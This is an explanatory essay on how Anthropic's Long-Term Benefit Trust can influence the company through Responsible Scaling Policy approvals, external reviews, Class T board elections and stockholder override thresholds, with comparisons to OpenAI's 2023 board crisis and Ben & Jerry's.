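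Anthropic picks the reviewers, subject to the trustees' approval. Reviewers need experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, including knowledge of how such tests can mislead. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on the goodwill of Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people must not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. The trustees can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company, but they can't appoint one themselves. The policy provides no way to resolve a deadlock if the trustees and Anthropic can't agree on a reviewer.

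The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and how the company could reduce the risks further. They also judge whether the redactions are justified and whether any conceal something relevant to a disagreement. Anthropic does not have to follow their recommendations. For the trustees, a review is mainly a way to get expertise they may lack, and perhaps to embarrass the company into changing course.

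A formal review should also give reviewers more freedom than other arrangements have. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of their review, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In a formal review, such a veto would be hard to reconcile with the RSP's terms for external review, which restrict what reviewers publish only to protect confidential information. Since the trustees had not requested a review of the August report, they had no occasion to insist on those terms. Mowshowitz thought they should at least request a review next time.

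### How Anthropic can change the rules

The trustees have these powers only as long as the policy grants them. They can object to a change in the RSP, but the board can overrule them, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a change before the day it takes effect. In principle, then, the board could remove the marginal risk rule during a dispute over a report. But the change would be very public, and the directors elected by the trust might refuse to support it.

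A change to a definition would attract less attention. In February 2026 the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. Since May it has covered models that could replace the scarce experts such a project would need. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models might give relevant groups significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, as Anthropic argues, but it also meant the company did not have to say it had crossed the threshold. The trustees had the right to give their views on the change but not to block it.

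Mowshowitz has come to expect that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, AI companies in general will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax its rules, but wants this to be much harder to do when a decision is pending. Requiring the trustees' approval would be one way to make it harder.

Anthropic has also repeatedly revised the threshold for automated AI research, most recently in July 2026. Because that threshold determines which models count as highly capable, each revision can change when an external review is required.

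### What did Anthropic activate in November 2026?

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported on the eve of the listing that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP. This almost certainly refers to the threshold for automated AI research. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares successive versions of the company's prospectus. On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By November 10, it had determined that the threshold was met.

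This threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

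The threshold had been close for some time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the unredacted report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. AP (2026) reported METR's broader finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. That alone would not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which also depends on why progress has sped up.

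Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, the company had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but together they make it hard to tell whether external review is now required.

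The policy requires a review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, which it defines as one that Anthropic concludes "crosses the threshold". If only future models cross it, the requirement will not apply until a Risk Report covers one of them. One could also argue that Anthropic has met the threshold as a company, so its most advanced models should already count. A summary of the company's plans at the threshold mentions Risk Reports "subject to external review" without any condition about redactions, but a footnote explains that the summary adds no commitments. The trustees can request a review of the next report, due by mid-February 2027, without resolving these questions.

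The determination did not give the trustees a right to approve anything, because their veto depends on how Anthropic justifies a decision, not on how capable its models are. The threshold triggers company plans that include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development and more systematic tests of how Claude behaves. Anthropic has not rewritten the policy to give the trust a larger role either. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on December 2.

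The determination might also require Anthropic to delay its work. If Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A forecast about future models could satisfy the first condition. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply, and the policy gives the trustees no formal part in that decision.

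On November 30, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Under the RSP, Anthropic can pause whenever it likes, and it can resume releases without the trustees' approval if it can defend the decision on absolute grounds. But during a long pause, competitors could release more powerful models. If Anthropic then wanted to resume because holding back no longer made the world much safer, it would need the trustees' approval.

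## What can the trustees do by choosing directors?

The trustees can choose most of Anthropic's board, and through it they could in principle stop a model that the RSP gives them no right to block. They could not have relied on this in October 2026, because one of the four board seats they fill was empty. The trust had chosen only three of the six serving directors, and the CEO could break a tie.

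### How Class T stock works

The trust's power over the board comes from a single share of Class T stock. According to loops, the trust held 1,000 of these shares until Anthropic combined them into one in September 2026. The share lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, but gives it no claim on profits and no vote on general stockholder matters.

Anthropic's October filing says the Class T directors will make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. Authorized members include empty seats, which cast no votes, so the trust can control most of the seats and still lack a majority at a meeting.

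The trust should be able to quickly remove a director it elected. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove a director without giving a reason, and if one class of stock elected the director, only that class votes on the removal. Stockholders can also usually act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting. As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust could in theory remove a director and elect a successor on the same day.

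According to the filing, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, so Anthropic may have agreed to exceptions. loops also found signs that the trust is party to a Voting Agreement that could require it to choose directors in certain ways. The agreement was not public in early October.

### From a worrying report to a changed decision

If the trustees read a Risk Report and concluded that a model already on sale had weak protections against misuse, they would probably begin by asking for more evidence. According to Morley and colleagues, an agreement with the company, separate from the RSP, lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. A trustee who suspected that the report left out a test result could ask for it without waiting for the next briefing. "Resources" might even include a paid technical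 adviser. The company can refuse some requests, for instance to protect confidential customer information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

The trustees could then take their concerns to the executives and directors. Advising them is part of the trustees' job, especially on AI's risks and its impact on society (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A well-argued warning might be enough to persuade them to strengthen a filter or postpone a launch.

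A Class T director could ask the board to vote on a model that has already been released. The RSP is only a company policy, so a majority of the board could override it and tell the CEO to withdraw the model or to hold back the next one until its protections improve. The board could also change the RSP so that the most capable models need its consent, as GovAI researchers proposed.

If the Class T directors did not share the trustees' concerns, the trustees could try to persuade them or replace them with people more likely to agree. New directors would still have to study the evidence and make up their own minds. If the board voted to intervene and the CEO refused to comply, the board could dismiss the CEO.

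### Why the trustees cannot give directors orders

The newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the October filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They have to work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

Class T directors owe the same duties as the rest of the board. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company, not for themselves or a sponsor. A director who voted to withdraw a model only because the trustees said so would arguably breach both duties. But because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a director who read the trustees' analysis and found it convincing could legally vote the same way.

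Whether the trustees can instruct directors or only persuade them matters little when the danger is obvious, but much more when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is with AI risk. The trustees might think a 2% chance of disaster is intolerable, while a director they elected thinks the estimate is too speculative to justify losing several billion dollars in sales. Both could be acting conscientiously, but only the director would have a vote on the decision.

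There is a good case for not letting the trustees dictate directors' votes. Directors are responsible for the whole company, including its finances and staff, and stockholders can sue them. If the trustees could dictate votes, they would in effect be running the board without a director's duties. The rule also protects Class T directors from pressure by the CEO, who also has no right to dictate their votes.

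The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees. It keeps veto rights on safety and security matters, according to Fried, who has compared how the two companies protect their missions and spoke to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's trustees have no such general power and, outside the few approvals in the RSP, must rely on directors who agree with them.

### How the trust filled its seats

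*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examines the schedule for increasing the number of board seats the trust fills from one of five to three. The trust was to gain the third seat on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust became entitled to fill a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, so the board must have determined around March 2024 that the company had reached $6 billion.

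The trust was much slower to choose directors than to gain the right to choose them.

| Date | Event | Seats the trust was entitled to fill | Its appointees then serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| July 2024 | Trust gains a second seat | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Trust gains a third seat | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | A majority | 2 |
| February 13, 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | A majority | 3 |
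| April 14, 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| May 22, 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 |

Kreps co-founded and ran the software company Confluent, and Hastings co-founded Netflix. Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and an official in the first Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Narasimhan is a physician and the CEO of the drug company Novartis.

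When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. That was about 17 months after the trust gained the right to a majority, but well within the four years Anthropic had promised in 2023. Kreps left 38 days later, and loops presumed he had a conflict of interest.

The count depends on treating Liddell as the trust's choice. Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not say this, and loops inferred it by elimination. Stein-Perlman explained the majority differently. He believed that in November 2024 the trust had gained control of the seat held by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the CEO's sister, and had never replaced her. On that view, the majority announced in April might have included a co-founder. The position was clearer by the autumn, when Reuters reported from a draft of the filing, in The Jerusalem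 Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), that general stockholders would elect both Amodeis and a third director, not yet named, and that the trust would elect the other four.

### Were the seats filled late?

Critics first asked about the trust's board elections in May 2024, when Stein-Perlman, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024), called on Anthropic to say whether and when the trust had elected anyone. Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment soon afterwards. One commenter was about 75% confident that the trust was behind schedule and that Anthropic had timed the announcement to limit bad publicity. Stein-Perlman thought the timing was probably a coincidence or a response to pressure inside the company, but still wanted to know whether the trust had met its deadline.

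When Kreps joined the board, Luke Muehlhauser left to focus on his work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, so the board still had four directors and an empty fifth seat. Stein-Perlman was reassured when Time magazine published the dates on which the trust would gain more seats, and said he no longer cared about seeing the fundraising milestones. He still worried about investors' power over the trust.

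The later delay is harder to excuse. For about six months from November 2024, the trust could have chosen three of the five directors but had chosen only one. Neither Anthropic nor the trust appears to have explained this in public. The trust was short of people, since two of its five original trustees had left by April 2024, and it may have preferred a long search to a poor choice. It may also have been content to leave Daniela Amodei in her seat. But a body that exists to hold management to account should be reluctant to leave management with more votes than the rules require, and should explain why if it does.

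### Counting the votes in October 2026

In early October, the trust's three appointees on the board were Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Holders of preferred stock had elected the other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. If each group had voted as a bloc, the results would have been as follows.

| Situation | Class T directors | Other directors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
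| One Class T seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Tie, which the CEO can break |
| Vacancy filled | 4 | 3 | Class T directors win |
| Vacancy filled, but one Class T director sides with management | 3 | 4 | Management wins |
| One seat vacant, CEO abstains from a vote on his own dismissal | 3 | 2 | Class T directors win |

Directors do not always vote in blocs. Razavi might side with the trust's appointees on a safety question, or Hastings might side with the Amodeis. The table shows only that the trustees could not count on a majority even if all their appointees agreed.

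The CEO gets an extra vote to break a tie if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the Class T directors proposed to stop a release and the vote was tied, the motion would fail even without the extra vote because it needs a majority, and the CEO already has authority to release the model. The extra vote matters more when management needs the board's consent. With the seat vacant, Dario Amodei could have pushed through a change to the RSP against the votes of all three Class T directors. He could also have won the board's approval for a Risk Report based on marginal risk analysis, although the trustees would still have had to approve it separately.

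Dario Amodei would lose the extra vote on a motion to dismiss him, because he plainly has a conflict of interest over his own job. The motion could then fail in a 3–3 tie if he cast his ordinary vote, or pass 3–2 if he abstained. Daniela Amodei might also have to consider whether she could vote impartially on her brother's dismissal.

Under earlier versions of the certificate, the board could need the consent of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of serving directors for certain matters listed in a private agreement with investors. The trust's planned majority of three directors out of five would have fallen just short, at 60%, and four out of seven is only 57%. According to loops, the certificate that Anthropic amended in September 2026 no longer includes this rule, though the private agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some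 powers.

There is no sign that the trust filled Kreps's seat before the listing. On October 7, loops still counted it as vacant and urged the trust to fill it. Anthropic's *Announcements* page listed no new director between the filing on October 26 and the start of the company's investor presentations on November 10. It is also unclear whether the tie-break survived. The cover of the filing summarises the new voting structure without mentioning a tie-break, and the last-minute amendment that loops expected could have removed it. The tie-break would matter less if the trust filled the seat, since a board of seven can tie only if someone is absent or abstains.

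### Can the trust act before a release?

The trustees could sign a removal within a day, but finding a good successor takes much longer. Kreps's seat was empty for at least four and a half months, and probably for nearly six by the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. If a worrying Risk Report led the trustees to look for a new director, the next report could therefore arrive before they had found a suitable person.

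Removing a director without a successor ready can even backfire. If one Class T director on a full seven-member board sides with management, management has a 4–3 majority. Removing that director leaves a 3–3 tie, which the CEO can break. The trustees need a replacement who is willing to join immediately and able to understand a complicated technical dispute within days. They could prepare by keeping a short list of vetted candidates, but neither the trust nor Anthropic has said whether such a list exists.

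Commercial pressure makes the delay more serious. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that having the best model on the market for longer was a clear economic advantage, but that more time for testing could make researchers more confident a model was safe. He said the company did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model it was unsure about. A slow process for replacing directors does little to prevent that, because management can go ahead with a launch while the search continues.

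The trustees' power to remove directors might still work as a threat. Directors who know that the trustees are paying attention may ask harder questions, and a CEO who expects the board to object to a release may improve the model's protections beforehand. But there is no public record of the trust removing a director, so nobody can be sure that it would. The directors it has chosen, such as Hastings and Narasimhan, also have wealth and reputations of their own. Losing a seat at Anthropic would embarrass them but would not ruin them, which makes them harder for both the trustees and management to pressure.

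Choosing the right directors in the first place is therefore probably the trust's most useful power. So far it has favoured experienced executives over specialists in AI safety. When Muehlhauser left, Stein-Perlman wished that a safety-focused director had replaced him. Mowshowitz thinks the trust itself looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Narasimhan's experience is more relevant than his job title suggests, since he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, which companies must test carefully before selling. Still, none of the four appointees built a career on studying how AI models could cause a catastrophe, so in a dispute over whether a test was adequate, they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff or outside experts.

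### What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the company's CEO, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. These directors formally had more power than Anthropic's trustees have. The non-profit controlled the business that made ChatGPT, its directors owed their duty to its mission and not to investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

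Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Besides their loyalty to Altman, they had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had announced Altman's return, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

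The directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They lost because the company would have been worth little without its staff. Stein-Perlman concluded that it is "dangerous to assume" that real power in an AI company matches what is on paper. A commenter on his post thought that Anthropic's board, too, probably had much less power in practice than the company's leaders and employees.

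Anthropic's leaders could be at least as hard to remove. The company's seven co-founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, according to The Jerusalem Post. They hold senior positions throughout the company. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei, it might also lose the president and the people who run the company's computing and research. Employees own stock, so many would lose money in a prolonged crisis.

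Investors and suppliers also have influence. Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post doubted that Amazon and Google would have put billions of dollars into a company that might really stop work for months or years. Someone replied that the two companies might have thought a long pause unlikely. Neither held voting shares in 2024, but a company can be vulnerable to its backers without giving them votes. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A board that halted Anthropic's main products for long would have to explain how the company could pay.

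These pressures would be weaker if the board demanded less. OpenAI's directors removed a popular CEO with little warning and did not give staff a detailed explanation at the time. Anthropic's board could instead delay one model for two months, cite a specific weakness in the model's protections and publish an external review that confirmed it. Many employees might accept that, particularly those who joined because of the company's promises about safety. The directors would need the evidence before they voted, so the trustees would have to raise their concerns well before the release date.

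## Why did critics say stockholders could undo the trust?

Under the arrangement Anthropic set up in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors had no vote with which to overrule its directors when they dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic did not announce how large a supermajority was needed, and it kept the Trust Agreement private until it filed for its listing in October 2026. Critics suspected that the trustees would keep their powers only as long as they did nothing investors disliked.

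Stockholders could override the trust, as critics said, and until November 2025 the terms for doing so were looser than Anthropic's description suggested. Amazon and Google probably could not use this power, although critics feared they could.

### Why Anthropic wanted an override

Anthropic called this one of the hardest parts of the design. It wanted the trust to withstand "end runs while the stakes are high", but it also thought that people rarely get something so new right on the first try. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, and the override was for cases in which they refused. Trustees elect their own successors, so without the override, a group that had stopped doing its job or had begun using its power over the board for a private cause could stay in place indefinitely.

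Morley and colleagues described three ways to make changes that could materially alter the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees could have used this route to expand their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.
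- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change alone.

According to the three lawyers, the same procedures applied to the Trust Agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the trust and the company.

### How many votes the certificate required

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which anyone can order from the state of Delaware, set out the votes needed to amend the clauses on the trust. Stein-Perlman ordered a copy in June 2024 and quoted the rule in full in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. An amendment needed the support of 75% of the board and of enough stockholders to meet a "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could meet it either by voting in three separate groups or by casting a very large share of all eligible votes.

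| Requirement | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group vote: founders' voting common stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| Group vote: Series A preferred stock | Majority | At least 50% |
| Group vote: other voting preferred stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| Alternative to the group vote: all eligible votes together | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Board of directors, whichever way stockholders voted | At least 75% | At least 75% |

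Preferred stock is the kind start-up investors usually buy, and Series A was Anthropic's 2021 funding round. The group vote succeeded only if each of the three groups reached its required share. Non-voting preferred stock did not count under either route, and the trust could not use its own Class T stock to block a vote of all stockholders together.

Secondary accounts often give the threshold as 75% rising to 85%, which is correct but leaves out the group vote, which could succeed with far fewer votes. Before November 2025, the group vote required only a simple majority of each group, not a supermajority. Anthropic had also said that the required supermajorities would increase as the trust's power phased in. In the certificate, they stayed the same while the trust went from one board seat to three, then rose once, a year after it became entitled to the third. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's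 description "odd and misleading" if it referred to the certificate, but said it might refer to the Trust Agreement instead. The certificate still had the same thresholds in March 2025.

The board requirement strongly protected the trust once the trust had filled its seats. On a full board of seven with four Class T directors, an amendment would have needed six votes. At least three Class T directors would therefore have had to vote to weaken the trust that elected them, and the trustees could have removed them first.

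The same requirement offered much less protection from May 2024 to May 2025, when the trust had appointed only one of the board's four directors. The other three made up exactly 75% of the board, although they would have fallen short if the certificate counted the empty fifth seat. They and simple majorities of the three stockholder groups might have been able to rewrite the clauses on the trust, if nothing else in the certificate prevented it. The trustees could have filled their vacant seats in response, but they would have needed to find suitable candidates quickly.

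### How large a bloc could protect the trust?

A group of stockholders who wanted to protect the trust had to defeat both the group vote and the vote of all stockholders together. The actual distribution of votes was not public, so the numbers here are invented. Take a company with 1,000 eligible votes:

- the founders have 200;
- the Series A investors have 100;
- the other voting preferred investors have 500;
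- employees and other holders of common stock have 200.

Under the thresholds in force from November 2025, the combined vote needs 850 votes in favour. The group vote needs 150 from the founders, 50 from the Series A investors and 375 from the other preferred investors, a total of 575. A change could therefore pass by the group vote with less than 60% of the votes.

| Who refuses | Group vote | Combined vote | Can stockholders still change the trust? |
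|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and other common holders, with 200 votes | Can pass, since it does not need them | Fails, with 800 in favour | Yes |
| Some founders, with 60 votes | Fails, with 140 of the founders' 200 | Passes, with 940 in favour | Yes |
| Some of the other preferred investors, with 140 votes | Fails, with 360 of their 500 | Passes, with 860 in favour | Yes |
| Most founders, with 160 votes | Fails, with 40 of the founders' 200 | Fails, with 840 in favour | No |

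To be sure of stopping a change, the objectors need more than 15% of all eligible votes. They also need enough votes in one of the three groups to defeat that group's vote: more than a quarter of the founders' stock, more than half of Series A, or more than a quarter of the other voting preferred stock. The employees in this example have 20% of the votes but can't protect the trust by themselves.

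Before November 2025, the group vote needed only 403 of the 1,000 votes: 101 from the founders, 51 from Series A and 251 from the other preferred investors. The founders could have blocked the group vote but not the combined vote, which required 750 votes. Even if every founder had refused, the remaining 800 votes would have been enough.

In this example, the higher thresholds gave the founders a veto over any attempt by outside investors to weaken the trust. That is valuable if investors are the main threat, but the founders include Anthropic's CEO and president, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. If the trustees opposed a release that both the founders and the investors wanted, the founders would have had less reason to use their veto to protect the trust.

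### Could Amazon and Google vote?

In May 2024, before he had seen the certificate, Stein-Perlman worried that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could easily reach a supermajority. Later that month, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that they could not, because neither company owned voting shares and so their holdings would not count towards any supermajority needed to rewrite the trust's rules. Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed, would not count either. Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic.

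Anthropic's answer ruled out the two most obvious candidates, but it also meant that the remaining stockholders needed fewer shares than the percentages suggest. If a third of the company's shares had no vote, holders of about 57% of all shares could cast 85% of the eligible votes. Stein-Perlman tried to identify those holders but gave up because some Series C shares had votes and others did not, and he could not tell which investors held which kind.

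Issuing or transferring stock could also change the distribution of votes. According to loops, the September 2026 certificate let a simple majority of the board issue more of the stock the certificate authorised, although some new issues triggered protections for existing investors if the preferred stockholders' director objected. The 2024 certificate gave the trust five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying at least half the voting power. That would have been enough time for the trustees to object, but probably not to recruit a director. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he did not know how much trouble that would cause the company.

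Investors without votes could still have had influence when Anthropic needed money. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, suggested to Time that the board might then have to accept unwelcome terms from a large technology company. For example, a new investor could have made its funding conditional on the trustees accepting weaker powers. If they had agreed, Anthropic would not have needed the stockholder override.

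### What Stein-Perlman established and what he suspected

Anthropic often cited the trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety and the public ahead of profit. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, Stein-Perlman objected that outsiders could not check this. Anthropic said stockholders could overrule the trustees, but it had not published the Trust Agreement or the size of the majority required. It had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He added that the threat of an override could be enough to restrain the trustees, even if stockholders never used it.

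He was right that stockholders could override the trust and that the terms for doing so were not readily available. What Anthropic had published was consistent with either a strong trust or a very weak one, so the "maybe" in his title was fair.

Stein-Perlman also took Anthropic's silence as a sign that the thresholds were embarrassingly low, because he could hardly imagine how else publishing a few percentages would hurt the company. The certificate gives this suspicion some support, since the thresholds were fairly low at the time. But Anthropic had filed them with the state, which suggests it was not trying to hide them. Private companies also seldom publish their agreements with investors, whether or not the terms are embarrassing. Neither point explains why Anthropic did not state the figures when people asked.

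He wanted Anthropic to publish how the trust could change and to promise to announce any changes. He thought it might be enough to let an outside auditor read the agreement and report on it. He also accepted that the trust's power might need limits, because someone might have to step in if it collapsed or acted illegitimately, or because investors might insist on a safeguard.

One commenter argued that people should expect mediocre results from boards and similar bodies until they see good evidence otherwise, because few work well and outsiders often struggle to tell which ones do. Another distinguished governance that is "ineffective by design" from governance that is "ineffective in practice". Publishing the Trust Agreement could show whether the design was sound, but not whether the trustees would use their powers. The second commenter also complained that critics of OpenAI and Anthropic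 offered few alternatives, and proposed prizes for better designs and trials at organisations where less was at stake.

In another reply, a commenter suggested that Anthropic might have created the trust to protect its leaders from stockholder lawsuits when they put safety first, rather than to force them to do so. Stein-Perlman answered that the company's status as a public benefit corporation already left them free to put safety first.

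After studying the certificate, Stein-Perlman became less worried about the voting rules. He tentatively came to think the threshold was very reasonable, but he still wanted to see the Trust Agreement.

### The case for a "kill switch"

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School expect the override to restrain the trustees, as Stein-Perlman feared, and they approve of it for that reason. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they call it a "kill switch" with which a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Anthropic describes the override in less drastic terms, mentioning only changes to "the Trust and its powers".

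Critics usually worry that bodies like the trust will do too little. Fried and Reiter agree that they might, but argue that people who answer to nobody may also do too much and defeat their own purpose. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, a group of independent directors, who chose their own successors, gained the power to protect the brand's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes.

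In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee, because they thought selling ice cream there conflicted with that mission. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever responded by overriding the directors and giving the licensee what it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

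Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI, where most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats and some of the researchers most concerned with safety later left. They think Anthropic's trustees are less likely to provoke such a crisis because investors can remove them. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he expects the trustees to "back off" if investors strongly dislike the trustees' plans. He acknowledged that the arrangement is untested, and thought others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

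Whether this is reassuring depends on whether stockholders or trustees are more likely to be wrong. Delaying a model costs stockholders a visible amount of money at once, but if the delay prevents a catastrophe, they may never find out. They could therefore object most strongly to a correct decision. But the trustees might misjudge a technical question and badly damage a company that is more careful than its rivals, and someone would then need the power to correct them.

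Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither closely resembles a dispute over a model's safety tests. At OpenAI, the dismissal was reversed mainly because employees threatened to leave. A kill switch might have made the directors more cautious, but employees could have made that threat with or without one.

Fried and Reiter may also overstate how easily investors could use the switch before the listing. If the certificate's thresholds applied, investors needed either the votes of 75% of the founders' voting stock or 85% of all eligible votes. Founders who supported the trustees and held more than 15% of the votes could have kept investors from reaching either threshold.

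### What later readings of the certificate found

Stein-Perlman could not reconcile two articles of the 2024 certificate. One appeared to let the board and a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust's powers. The other appeared to stop Anthropic from weakening the holder of the Class T stock for as long as that stock existed, which would be until the trust chose to convert it. Read literally, the second article would have let the trust keep its powers forever. He thought this reading "seems crazy" and assumed he had misunderstood something. He found no major problems elsewhere, but he is not a corporate lawyer and admitted he would probably miss a well-disguised loophole.

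On October 7, 2026, loops published an analysis of the certificate, which Anthropic had amended that September, and found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the trust. To convert the Class T stock into ordinary common stock, Anthropic needed the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the Trust Agreement, and presumed that the agreement let some large majority of stockholders dissolve it.

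This is hard to reconcile with Morley and colleagues' statement that the certificate and the Trust Agreement used the same amendment procedures. Anthropic may have changed the certificate since 2024, or loops may have read literally the article that Stein-Perlman thought he had misunderstood.

In either case, the certificate could stop the company from bypassing the trust, but the need for the trust's consent was only as strong a protection as the Trust Agreement. If a supermajority of stockholders could amend the agreement, they might have been able to replace the trustees with people they preferred. The new trustees would then have controlled the Class T stock, and could have agreed to convert it or kept it and elected directors whom the investors liked.

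Stein-Perlman had already expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from the unpublished agreement. The Voting Agreement, which defined "founders" for the group vote, was also private, so a reader of the certificate could not be sure whose votes counted.

loops urged Anthropic to publish both agreements. The company's stated purpose is to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so the public has an interest in knowing who controls it. The trust had no duty to file the Trust Agreement publicly, and it became available only as an exhibit to the October 26 filing, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported. The trustees themselves presumably knew the terms all along, so the secrecy need not have made them any weaker. But for three years it kept employees, customers and lawmakers from judging how far they could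 rely on a safeguard that Anthropic often mentioned.

### Who could take the trustees to court?

Stockholders could use the override to change the trust's rules. The company and groups of long-standing stockholders also had a separate right to enforce the existing rules, presumably by asking a court to make the trustees follow them. Morley and colleagues did not say how much stock a group needed or how long it must have held the stock. Anthropic may have added the holding period to keep out activist investors who would buy shares to start a dispute.

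This at first looked to Stein-Perlman like a straightforward way for Anthropic or its investors to subvert the trust. He later reported, in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that an independent person had told him it was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its rules. He was relieved but had not verified the explanation. It is plausible, because Delaware's statute on purpose trusts allows the trust agreement to name enforcers.

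The choice of enforcers is still open to objection, because investors would have a motive to sue trustees who tried to stop a profitable release. The investors could argue that the trustees had neglected the trust's purpose, which includes balancing stockholders' financial interests against the mission. A court might well reject the argument, but the trustees would have to defend themselves in the meantime.

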